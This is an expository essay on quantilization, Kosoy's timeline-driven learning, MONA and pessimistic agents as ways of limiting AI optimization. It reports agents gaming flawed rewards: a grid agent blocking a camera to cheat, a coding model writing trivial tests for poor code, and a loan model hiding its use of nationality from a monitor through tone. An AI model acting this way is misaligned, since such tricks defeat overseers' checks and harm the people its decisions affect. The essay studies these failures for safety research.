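Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reported the first tests of quantilization in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1 each. The quantilizer explored the grid, listed the tiles whose visible reward was above a threshold, picked one at random and stayed there. Its base distribution was in effect a uniform choice of tile, not an imitation of a human.

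Everitt and colleagues proved that this does well if corrupt states are rare and good ones plentiful. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent falls short of the best possible reward by no more than about 0.06 per step. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile and had a true reward below 0.04 in every version of the grid. With four good tiles, the quantilizer averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold.

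With one good tile, its averages were 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05 as the threshold rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.8. This is odd, because only the good tile and the corrupt one cleared each threshold, and an agent that chose evenly between them would average 0.45 every time. So the working program evidently departed from the ideal agent, which is the only one the proof covers. This was also the hardest version of the task, where the theorem's assumption of plentiful good states fails.

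The same paper shows that adding randomness isn't enough. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a thousand others all lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always land in the corrupt state, and an agent that samples among high-scoring plans has the same problem, because most of those plans exploit a single fault. Everitt and colleagues therefore make their agent choose among states, so the number of routes to a fault doesn't affect the choice. When the base distribution is a user's policy, the harm bound depends on how often she triggers the fault by all routes combined, even if she does so in many small ways.

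In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In each game he compared a neural network that imitated all the recorded play, quantilizers that imitated only the top-scoring fraction of it, and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed score.

In Mountain Car, the player has to drive a weak car out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the flawed score rewarded being far to the right. The maximizer parked on the right-hand slope and never reached the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel as far as it can without falling, but the flawed score rewarded leaning forward at the ankle, so the maximizer leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball, the flawed score was the game's own, and the true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.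 The maximizer trapped the ball. Carey recorded 901 Mountain Car attempts by hand and took 380 human games of Video Pinball from an existing collection.

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true score in all three games. They did less well against plain imitation, the comparison that shows whether quantilization improves on the user's own performance. In Hopper, a quantilizer with φ at 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. These results didn't match the theory, since Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden part was a pure penalty.

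Carey mentions two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The AI had only samples of human play, and the networks copied even those imperfectly. There were also few samples to learn from: the top 1% was about four of the 380 pinball games and nine of the Mountain Car attempts, compared with nearly 40 for Hopper, where the method worked. That may partly explain the difference in results, though each setting had only five training runs. The paper's description of its methods also gives fractions from 0.125 to 0.5, but its one clear success used 0.01.

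### Newer tests with best-of-n sampling

Recent evidence comes mostly from best-of-n sampling, a close relative of quantilization. A language model writes n answers to a question, a scoring model rates them, and the system returns the highest-rated one. Any particular answer is at most n times as likely to appear among n draws as in one draw. Best-of-n therefore satisfies a ratio cap of n, and its average harm is at most n times the base model's.

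It gets less value from that cap than a quantilizer does. If the shopkeeper's AI drew ten of her possible orders and took the best-looking one, it would pick D 9.6% of the time, almost as often as the quantilizer with φ at 0.1. But it would pick C only 56% of the time and B 34%, because many sets of ten contain neither C nor D. Its true value is 0.65, compared with 0.72 for the quantilizer.

As with φ, there can be a best value of n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this first in a synthetic test. The researchers made the scores unreliable at the extreme high end, and the true reward eventually fell as n rose. They then used a small language model to generate 12,600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They treated one scoring model's scores as the true reward and trained flawed copies on its preferences. Where the flawed scores led to worse choices, the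 researchers could find the n that gave the highest true reward. They could do this because their experiments included a measure of the true reward, which the shopkeeper doesn't have.

A designer also can't find a safe n once and reuse it. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tested 13 learned scoring models. When one of them, Eurus-RM-7B, chose among 32 samples on the same set of programming problems, performance was 0.011 below its peak with Llama 3 8B as the base distribution and 0.178 below with Claude 3 Haiku. The paper rules out a safe number of samples across tasks, because a minority of answers with bad errors near the top can determine what a strict selection returns. The errors at the top also tended to be polished answers rather than malformed ones, which would make them harder for a person to spot.

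Another remedy is to correct the scores and leave the sampling alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n goes wrong when the score is accurate only for typical answers, and it subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look atypical. In the shopkeeper's case, if the penalty were over 0.15 larger for D than for C, C would rank above D. A quantilizer with φ lowered to 0.09 would then take C every week and recover the whole 0.08, though at 0.1 it would still take D one week in ten. But C is itself uncommon, so a penalty on every departure from habit would push the AI back toward repeating last week's order.

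### Is a quantilizer only a maximizer with a short message?

Some critics consider quantilization a failure because, they argue, it is equivalent to limiting the length of a maximizer's messages, which safety researchers had already found inadequate. Few people would trust a dangerous maximizer just because of such a limit. The critics compare a quantilizer with φ at 1/2ⁿ to a perfect maximizer that may choose any plan but must specify it in n bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They claim that the two do about equally well at any goal, give or take a fixed number of bits.

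The argument has to show that each agent can match the other. To see how the maximizer can match the quantilizer, imagine a numbered list of plans drawn from the base distribution by a fixed pseudo-random procedure. About one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top group, so such a plan should turn up by about position 2ⁿ, and stating that position takes roughly n bits. To see how the quantilizer can match the maximizer, suppose the base distribution gives every n-bit plan a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. The best n-bit plan is then probable enough to fill the whole top group by itself, so the quantilizer has to choose it or something that scores at least as well.

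The quantilizer's half of the argument depends on a base distribution in which plans with short descriptions are likely. This is true of a uniform distribution over computer programs, but not of a person's behaviour. Three bits are enough to name any of the shopkeeper's five actions, so a maximizer with three bits would choose E, while a quantilizer with φ at 1/8 never would. Excluding E is a loss here, but "empty the customer's bank account" is also a short description, and it has zero probability under an honest user's policy. If the base distribution is the user's policy, the bits measure how surprising a plan would be coming from her, and the quantilizer can't choose a plan she would never follow, however short its description.

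The equivalence also applies only to scores, not to harm. A maximizer with a fixed list returns the same plan every time, and that plan might be one the user would follow once in 10¹⁴ tries. The maximizer then makes the plan 10¹⁴ times as likely, even if ten bits are enough to specify it. The ten-bit quantilizer can't raise any plan's probability by more than a factor of 1,024. If the maximizer drew a fresh list at random from the user's behaviour each time, it would become best-of-n with 1,024 samples, and the same cap would protect her. The protection therefore comes from sampling her behaviour at random, and a limit on message length doesn't replace it.

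The critics are right that a small φ allows a great deal of optimization. A φ of about one in a million corresponds to twenty bits of optimization. If the shopkeeper has a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling into a disastrous plan that scores well, a quantilizer with that φ may follow the plan every time. The bits also add up when the AI chooses afresh at each step, so ten separate decisions with φ at 0.1 come to about 33 bits.

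## Improving the user's course one short step at a time

A quantilizer succeeds at most 1/φ times as often as its user, so it offers little on a task that she would almost certainly fail. Kosoy's way around this is to quantilize over a short period, hand the task back in a better state, and then do the same again. She calls the method Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. (She later noted that her first outline was not entirely right and linked to a revised version.)

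The timeline is a running forecast in which the user reports, at every step, how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by various future dates if she carries on without the AI. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes imagines an entry with a 0.01% chance of success within the hour, a 0.01% chance of failure and a 99.98% chance that she is still working on it. At first the AI mostly delegates to her. It learns what she tends to do and how her forecasts change afterwards, until it can predict better than she can which of her actions will improve them. Then it begins to take over for short periods. It samples courses of action from her policy, favours those it expects to end in a better forecast, and carries one out. She then reports a new forecast, and the process repeats.

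Kosoy counts corruption as failing the task, so the user's forecast of failure within the next hour includes the chance of corruption. The AI can therefore use that forecast to estimate ε, the harm the user would do on her own. The designers of an ordinary quantilizer have to estimate ε some other way. On a hard task, people usually expect to fail eventually but not soon, so the estimate can be small even if the user has little hope for the project.

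### When an hour is worth the risk

In Byrnes's example, the user gives herself a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without failing. The AI draws five samples of what she might do in that hour and picks the one it expects to leave her most optimistic. Each sample has at most a 1% chance of containing a disaster, so even if the AI always mistakes a disaster for the best option, the risk is at most about 5%. The rest of the time, it probably does much better than she would have. If the AI can show that the gain outweighs the added risk, it acts in her place for the hour. Otherwise it delegates to her.

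Suppose the user puts her chance of eventual success at 10%, and the AI expects her honest forecasts after its hour to average 12%. Her overall chance is then at least 95% of 12%, or 11.4%, so the AI should act. If the forecasts would average only 10.4%, her chance is guaranteed only to be at least 9.9%, so the AI should delegate. If she starts at 97%, no improvement can justify a 5% risk, because even certain success in the other 95% of cases would leave her below 97%. The method is therefore most useful on hard tasks, where a single quantilization helps least.

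The risk also accumulates. At 5% an hour, it could reach 34% after eight one-hour rounds, compared with 8% for the user alone. The benefit of each round has to make up for its risk, so a long series of rounds needs a much smaller hourly risk than the one in the example.

Each forecast assumes that the AI gives no further help, so the AI gains nothing by leaving work that only it could finish, such as half-refiled accounts. This is how the method tries to meet Kosoy's requirement that people can switch the AI off without ending up worse off, at least at the end of each round.

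### Four weeks to design a pump

Suppose an engineer has four weeks to design a pump, with one stage of work each week. She has a one in ten chance of passing each stage and can't make up a missed stage later. Each week she also has a 0.25% chance of corruption, meaning she types in a wrong calibration figure that makes every later test seem to go well. Working alone, she succeeds one time in 10,000.

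One quantilization over the whole four weeks, with φ at 0.1, can raise this to at most one in 1,000. A smaller φ hardly helps. She has about a 1% chance of entering a wrong figure at some point, so among the plans that seem to succeed, false successes outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. An AI that chose only among those plans would really succeed about 1% of the time. Kosoy says she uses timelines because most apparent successes on a hard task may be corrupted reports.

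Within a single week, however, real progress is 40 times as likely as a wrong figure. If the AI quantilizes one week at a time, the top tenth of the engineer's behaviour contains, at worst, the 0.25% chance of a wrong figure and a 9.75% chance of real progress, so the AI passes the stage 97.5% of the time. Over four weeks it succeeds about 90% of the time (0.975⁴), and the chance of corruption is at most about 10%. The AI can use the engineer's forecasts as a guide because her chance of finishing alone rises tenfold with each stage, from 0.01% to 0.1%, then 1%, then 10%.

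| | Real success | Corruption | Largest factor by which a four-week plan becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 0.01% | about 1% | 1 |
| One round of four weeks | at most 0.1% | at most 10% | 10 |
| Two rounds of two weeks | at most 1% | at most 10% | 100 |
| Four rounds of one week | about 90% | at most 10% | 10,000 |

If the best unrestricted policy always succeeds, shorter rounds reduce the price of safety from 99.9 successes in 100 to about 10. They do this without raising the limit on corruption because success takes four weeks, while the wrong figure takes only one. The AI can make anything that happens within a round ten times as likely, and these factors multiply across rounds, so it can make something spread over four rounds 10,000 times as likely.

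Slow harm gets the same boost. Suppose the engineer has a one in ten chance each week of loosening the test standard slightly, always for reasons that seem good, and a useless pump passes only if she loosens it all four times. Alone, she would do this once in 10,000 attempts. With a single four-week quantilization, it would happen at most once in 1,000. With four weekly rounds, it could happen every time if the looser standard made each week's forecast look best. The method relies on harm showing up within the round that causes it. The AI would get no warning from her forecast of failure within the week, because the failure takes all four weeks to develop.

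The user must also be able to see progress. Suppose the engineer has one attempt to enter a four-digit code. If a light comes on after each correct digit, she can see her chances improve, and the AI can do as well as it does with the pump. If the light comes on only after the last digit, her forecast after the first digit is the same whatever she typed. The method ranks actions by her forecasts, so even an AI that knew the code would have no basis for preferring the right first digit. It could choose only the last digit well, and it would succeed about one time in 1,000, the same as with a single round.

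The forecasts must also be honest and calibrated. If the engineer says that her weekly risk of corruption is 0.25% when it is really 2.5%, the top tenth of her behaviour may be a quarter corruption. Four rounds then succeed only 32% of the time and end in corruption the other 68%, whereas her risk of corruption working alone is about 10%. This is still an improvement by Kosoy's measure, which counts corruption as one more way of failing, because the engineer alone nearly always fails. That measure is reasonable for the task Kosoy had in mind, a defence system against malign AI, where failure might itself be a disaster, but it is less reasonable for a pump. Even with accurate forecasts, the engineer does better alone if corruption is more than about ten times as bad as a working pump is good.

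These conditions are demanding, but Kosoy considers them weaker than those of her earlier proposals, one of which required the user to take the best action more often than any other action. She first solves a problem under generous assumptions about people and then relaxes them.

### Could human-like steps serve the AI's own ends?

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected that repetition badly weakens a quantilizer's protection. In his example, a powerful AI cares above all about turning off the stars until the universe is colder. This frightens people, so the AI looks for ways to do it that don't. Kosoy answered that if the user would hardly ever decide to turn off the stars, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either. Steiner replied that turning off the stars is a state the AI could reach through many ordinary actions, not a single action, and that an AI that foresees consequences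 better than people do could keep choosing the actions that lead there.

Steiner's arithmetic is right, because the factors from separate rounds multiply. If the AI ranked each round's options by how well they served some distant goal of its own, capping each round separately would protect the user very little.

Kosoy's better answer was that in each round her AI aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that round, rather than setting itself a long-term goal and plotting a course to it that stays close to human behaviour. Steiner agreed that this removed his objection as he had put it, but remarked that it relies heavily on the user's estimates. He later repeated the general warning that pushing a quantilizer too hard gives you an unaligned intelligence acting through human-like behaviour, but made an exception for the timeline method because it relies on the human to say how good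 things are.

The remaining objection is this reliance on the user's estimates, which grows with every round. After four good weeks, the engineer is in a position she would have reached alone once in 10,000 attempts, and after ten, once in 10 billion. Her earlier forecasts may have been excellent, but she made none of them in a position like this one, so her record is weak evidence that she is still calibrated. An AI that keeps steering towards whatever makes her more hopeful will also keep steering towards positions she is wrongly hopeful about.

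Kosoy's answer also assumes that the AI aims only to predict accurately. Byrnes points out that it must predict both what the user will do next and how she will later assess the result. He accepts that accurate predictions would make the system about as safe as the user working alone, but he questions how anyone would get them from a very capable learning system. Such a system may need to plan in order to learn, and a system that plans can end up pursuing something other than accuracy. He expects attempts to prove the system's accuracy to fail until researchers deal with that problem directly. Kosoy thinks her framework already includes the problem, as harmful hypotheses in the AI's prior.

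### What chess suggests about the limits

Steiner also worried that the principle allows superhuman results only through states that people recognize as good. Chess programs beat people partly by playing moves that people consider bad. He saw that the example might support Kosoy, because a program limited to moves that some group of players recognized as good could plausibly still beat every player in the group. But the players might be wrong about why the moves were good. The game would then be a series of pleasant surprises, and a program that relied on surprises in chess might also rely on them where they were less welcome. Steiner suspected that players would misjudge a large share of the best chess moves, even of those they themselves rated best.

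Kosoy didn't think it was enough to say that people evaluate well and search badly, because they evaluate badly in Steiner's example. She preferred to think of the AI as having information that the user lacks. If you know that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game, you know it is good without needing the skill to see why. This suggests a way to lose less performance to the safety restriction, because a user who can trust where an action came from can approve of actions she doesn't understand. Steiner still would not want an AI to use that model of people when inferring his values.

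In chess, Kosoy's method would look for a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the user rates highly but would need luck to reach. Repeating this throughout the game should produce play well above the user's level, but below that of a program that simply tried to win. A queen sacrifice that pays off twelve moves later looks like a lost queen after three, unless the user can foresee the payoff. A longer sequence would include the payoff, but the user would be less likely to find the whole sequence by chance, so the quantilizer's cap on success would be more restrictive. Kosoy conceded that such an AI might be unable to compete with an unrestricted, unaligned one, but added that it "might be good enough".

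### MONA, a tested relative

Kosoy's method is a theoretical outline, but researchers have tested a related one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method developed at Google DeepMind whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early action for everything that later follows from it, so a system can learn to set up a trick on Monday that pays off on Friday. MONA trains each step only on the reward for that step:

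$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

Here s is the situation, a is an action and rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval term, rᴬ, is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgment without waiting for the outcome. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

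As in Kosoy's method, a human forecast replaces the AI's own long-range planning. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce the approval, and one that they consider among the safest and most restrictive is close to Kosoy's timeline. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves of actions that would help her do so. Farquhar and colleagues generally prefer a looser version, in which she judges an action assuming the AI will continue, because evaluating a plan is easier than carrying it out.

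MONA and the timeline method protect against different mistakes. The engineer's wrong calibration figure earns nothing extra under MONA, because the overseer judges the entry before any flattering test results arrive. It does earn extra under the timeline method, because the engineer reports after seeing those results. But MONA doesn't sample from a user's policy and has no ratio cap, so if an action fools the overseer at once, a MONA agent may learn to take it every time.

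### What the tests found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier steps.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic rater scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers so that training would have something to improve.

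In another setting, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, though it almost never triggered the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as high as was possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its performance.

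The last was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but the MONA agent didn't. The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely, while less accurate approval meant that the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the approval was quite noisy, the agent performed well without cheating at a range of horizons in between.

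They also tried basing the approval on outcomes. In the loan setting, a fixed copy of a model made the decision from the new summary, and its result became the approval score. The trained model quickly learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed model responded to it. So short-sighted training isn't enough if the overseer's judgment reflects the results of the trick. The timeline method could have the same problem, because the user reports after she has seen some of the results.

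David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, discussed a subtler form of the problem in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that approval is most dangerous when the overseer can foresee that a plan will produce a good-looking result but can't see the bad way it does so. An overseer who foresees less won't reward the plan, and one who foresees more will reject it. Lindner thought this partial foresight was unlikely in a person thinking a plan through, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where some traders might spot the trick and bet on its success.

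### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would go on to achieve from each situation, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every situation. It improves on her by one well-chosen step at each point, rather than only matching her as imitation does. The proof measures value by the specified reward, so it doesn't show that the agent is better by the user's true standards. It also doesn't rule out tricks that take several steps. An agent can stumble into the first half of such a trick because that half happens to look good by itself, and then learn the rest.

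To illustrate the drawback, they point to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it looked like a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have seen its value. Filan thought the example was less damaging than it sounds, because Lee and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, and some openings discovered by Go programs begin to make sense to people when they look about ten moves ahead. He proposed training a Go program using a good amateur's evaluations as the approval, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner told AXRP that he expected some exceptional moves to remain out of reach, but thought the program might still become significantly superhuman. He compared this to research proposals, where he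 often recognizes an excellent idea that he would not have had.

We can't tell from the published tests how much performance the restriction sacrifices. Farquhar and colleagues chose settings in which the measured reward was misleading, so the restricted agent did better by the true standard than the unrestricted one. The loss depends on the opposite case, where a strange plan really is good. Lindner acknowledged the choice of settings and said that nobody would build a coding agent quite the way his team had. A further experiment, with two agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent. Lindner also saw no clear winner between MONA and quantilizers, since both can trade safety for performance, and he wanted somebody to compare them in practice.

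Both stepwise methods raise the same problem of how long a step should be. Lindner's rule is to use the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. For example, an agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and being scored on the result. Longer steps let the agent discover more, but MONA doesn't protect against a trick that fits inside one step. In the programming setting, the model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. A separate penalty on long programs discouraged this.

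The results also depend on how good the approval is. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the released data from a neural-network version of the grid game. The ordinarily trained agent cheated in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. The MONA agent was trained with ideal approval, computed from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced this approval with simple classifiers that learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best of the resulting agents didn't cheat either, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. This result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat.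 Longer training might restore either the performance or the cheating.

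## Why better strategies can exist, depending on the prior

Quantilization and the timeline method both build on the user's policy, so neither can make use of an action she would never take. Kosoy's own definition of the AI is wider. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility for the user among all those that satisfy the Hippocratic principle:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in H}\;\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi\mu_\upsilon}[U_\upsilon]\big]$$

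H is the set of policies that satisfy the principle, and U_υ is the user's utility in universe υ. A suitably cautious quantilizer belongs to H, so this constrained maximizer has at least as high an expected utility as the quantilizer, and a higher one if H contains a better policy. But this expected utility is an average over the AI's prior ζ, so the constrained maximizer may still do worse than the quantilizer in the real universe.

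### An order the shopkeeper would never place

The shopkeeper in the quantilization example never bases her orders on a weather model. Suppose an ordinary week is worth 0.55 to her. Under most of the AI's hypotheses, an order based on the weather model would be worth 0.95, a gain of 0.4. Under the rest, the model suits a different climate and the order would be worth 0.05, a loss of 0.5. The allowance ε is 0.01.

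If the bad hypotheses have a total probability of 0.05, the expected gain is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.355. The penalty in Kosoy's inequality is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is over the allowance, so the AI may not simply place the order. If the bad hypotheses have a total probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.005 and the AI may place it.

| Probability of the bad hypotheses | Expected gain | Penalty | Highest permitted chance of placing the order |
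|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.220 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.355 | 0.025 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0.382 | 0.010 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.391 | 0.005 | 100% |

The shopkeeper's chance of placing the order is zero in every row, but that doesn't affect the result. Her policy matters only because it sets the 0.55 that the AI has to match. The gain of 0.4 counts as zero in the inequality, so it can't offset the loss of 0.5 in another universe. If it did, the AI could place the order as long as the bad hypotheses had a probability below 44%, whereas the limit under Kosoy's rule is 2%.

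The last column covers strategies that randomize. If the AI places the order 40% of the time and otherwise leaves the decision to the shopkeeper, its loss in the bad universes falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If those universes have a probability of 0.05, the penalty is exactly 0.01.

Randomizing can even improve on the baseline under every plausible model when no single action does. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) look for policies that do at least as well as a baseline under every model in a plausible set, which is close to Kosoy's rule with ε at zero. In one example, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other, while one alternative earns 3 and 1 and another earns 2 and 2. Neither alternative beats the baseline under both models, but a coin flip between them averages 2.5 and 1.5, half a point better under each.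 A common safety test would reject the coin flip because it compares the new policy's worst case (1.5) with the baseline's best case (2). Petrik and colleagues compare the policies under the same model, just as Kosoy's inequality measures the shortfall separately in each universe.

Gains can still offset losses within one universe, so improvements the AI is sure of can let it try others it is less sure of. Suppose the AI is sure that an order worked out from past sales is worth 0.8, and uses that as its fallback instead of leaving the decision to the shopkeeper. With the bad hypotheses at 0.05, it may now place the weather-based order 60% of the time. In the bad universes it averages 0.35, which is 0.2 below the shopkeeper, so the penalty is again 0.01.

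All these calculations use the AI's probabilities. Suppose the AI gives the bad hypotheses a probability of 0.01, but one of them is true. The constrained maximizer places the weather-based order and gets 0.05 that week, while the earlier quantilizer with φ at 0.1 gets 0.72. Under the AI's prior, the constrained maximizer was the better choice, with an expected value of 0.94. But the quantilizer's cap on harm would hold even if all the AI's beliefs about weather models were false.

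### When any strange action might be a disaster

At the cautious extreme, the AI has no information about hidden harm. Carey's theorem shows that in this case, if the harm of an unfamiliar action has no upper limit, only a policy that stays within the support has a guarantee. An AI with a prior can end up in much the same position if, for every unfamiliar action, it gives substantial probability to a hypothesis on which that action is ruinous.

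*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much performance an agent can lose with such a prior. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" on which any departure from that policy very probably leads to zero reward forever. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the policy has an expected reward slightly above 0.1. The agent assigns a probability of about 91% to getting zero reward forever if it departs, so departing is worth at most 0.09 to it, and it keeps to the policy.

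The agent also never corrects its belief. As long as it follows the policy, the ruinous environment and the harmless one produce the same observations, so the probability stays at 91%. If the policy is that of a poor user and the best possible reward is 1, the price of safety is nearly 0.9, all of it due to this untested belief.

The usual remedy, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is to make the agent explore, for example by Thompson sampling, in which it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. But exploring can also lead the agent into a trap. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy calls the failure caused by too much caution "Bayesian paranoia" and proposes to avoid both dangers by letting a human advisor do the exploring. More recent work suggests that relying on human help need not sacrifice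 much reward. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) prove that in their setting any algorithm that avoids catastrophe by asking for help also guarantees high reward, even where some mistakes are irreversible.

An advisor can't settle the question of an action she never takes, however. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, show why. Let μ be the true world and μ with the subscript E a world that is identical until some event E happens and gives zero reward ever after. As long as E has not happened, the two worlds predict everything equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged:

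$$w(\mu_E\mid h)=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h)$$

Here w is the agent's probability for a world after the history h, and the constant c with the subscript E is the ratio of the two probabilities in the prior. If the AI starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a weather-based order is harmless, and the hypotheses differ only in what such an order would do, ten years of watching the shopkeeper will leave the odds at 19 to 1. (Her avoidance of the order would be evidence only if the AI assumed that she had her reasons.)

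Other evidence may change the odds without anybody placing the order. Suppose the weather model's forecasts are right nine days in ten if it suits the local climate, and six days in ten if it doesn't. Each correct forecast then multiplies the odds by 1.5. Three in a row raise them from 19 to 1 to about 64 to 1, which lowers the probability of the bad hypotheses to 1.5%, below the 2% limit. So whether an action outside the support can become permissible depends partly on whether the AI can safely check something that the harmful and harmless hypotheses predict differently.

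### How much pessimism is enough

Cohen and Hutter turn pessimism into a design. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan whose worst result under those models is best. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that its class of models is rich enough to describe, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

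$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world. As β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor would never take, as long as the class of models can represent that event too.

A pessimistic agent can still improve on its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads earns 1 and tails earns a half. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time, because it has seen both actions and has no reason to expect either to turn out badly.

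The formula also shows that the less probable the prior makes a disaster, the more pessimistic the agent must be to avoid it. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 1%, and the version in which E is ruinous is a thousand times less probable than that. To keep the chance of causing E below 1%, the agent must cover all but one ten-millionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent could first watch the mentor for a long time, which would raise the probability of the true world. If it rose nearly to 1, covering all but one hundred-thousandth would be enough. But the ruinous version would still be a thousand times less probable than the true world, because that ratio stays fixed until E happens.

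Planning for the worst in this way can also be absurd. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) mention a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. They would let the designer choose how cautious the robot should be. They argue that a self-driving car should treat a strange object in the road as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner needn't be so careful about a strange pattern on the carpet. Their algorithm uses demonstrations to estimate how probable different goals are for the demonstrator. It then balances average performance overall against average performance in the worst few percent of cases. One version measures both relative to the demonstrator's performance.

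In the shop example, when the bad hypotheses have a probability of 0.05, the weather-based order gains 0.355 on average and loses 0.5 in the worst 5% of cases. Weighting these two figures equally gives about −0.07, so the AI would keep to the shopkeeper's habits. When the probability is 0.01, the worst 5% of cases include some good ones and average a gain of 0.22, so the AI would place the order. These choices match Kosoy's rule, but only because the weights are equal. If the average counted for 60%, the AI would place the order even at 0.05, because this method lets a large enough average gain outweigh a bad worst case.

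According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), a follow-up to that work, such an agent imitates the demonstrator where it is unsure whether a state is good. Where it is confident, it can seek out good states more often and avoid bad ones more reliably than the demonstrator does. Kosoy's constrained maximizer should behave similarly, and the performance it loses to the safety constraint should be lost mainly in situations where it is unsure.

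### Knowing something the user doesn't

An AI can therefore take an action its user would be unlikely to take, if it has good grounds for confidence in that action. Kosoy's example is a chess move found by exhaustive search. Suppose such a search of an endgame shows that giving up a rook forces a win, and that the user would find the move one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with φ at 0.1 would play it at most one time in 100. The constrained maximizer can play it every time, because the rules of chess are the same under every hypothesis in its prior and the shortfall is zero under all of them.

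Kosoy had another reason to reject the idea that people judge plans well but search for them badly. To infer the user's goals from her actions, the AI has to assume that she is fairly good at finding ways to achieve them. Kosoy therefore treats the user as good at both judging and searching, and gives the AI actions and observations that the user lacks. For instance, the AI might consult an outside computer and treat the answers as observations. Kosoy thinks a full account would need infra-Bayesianism, her theory of hypotheses that leave some questions open, because the user may have no definite probabilities for what the computer will report.

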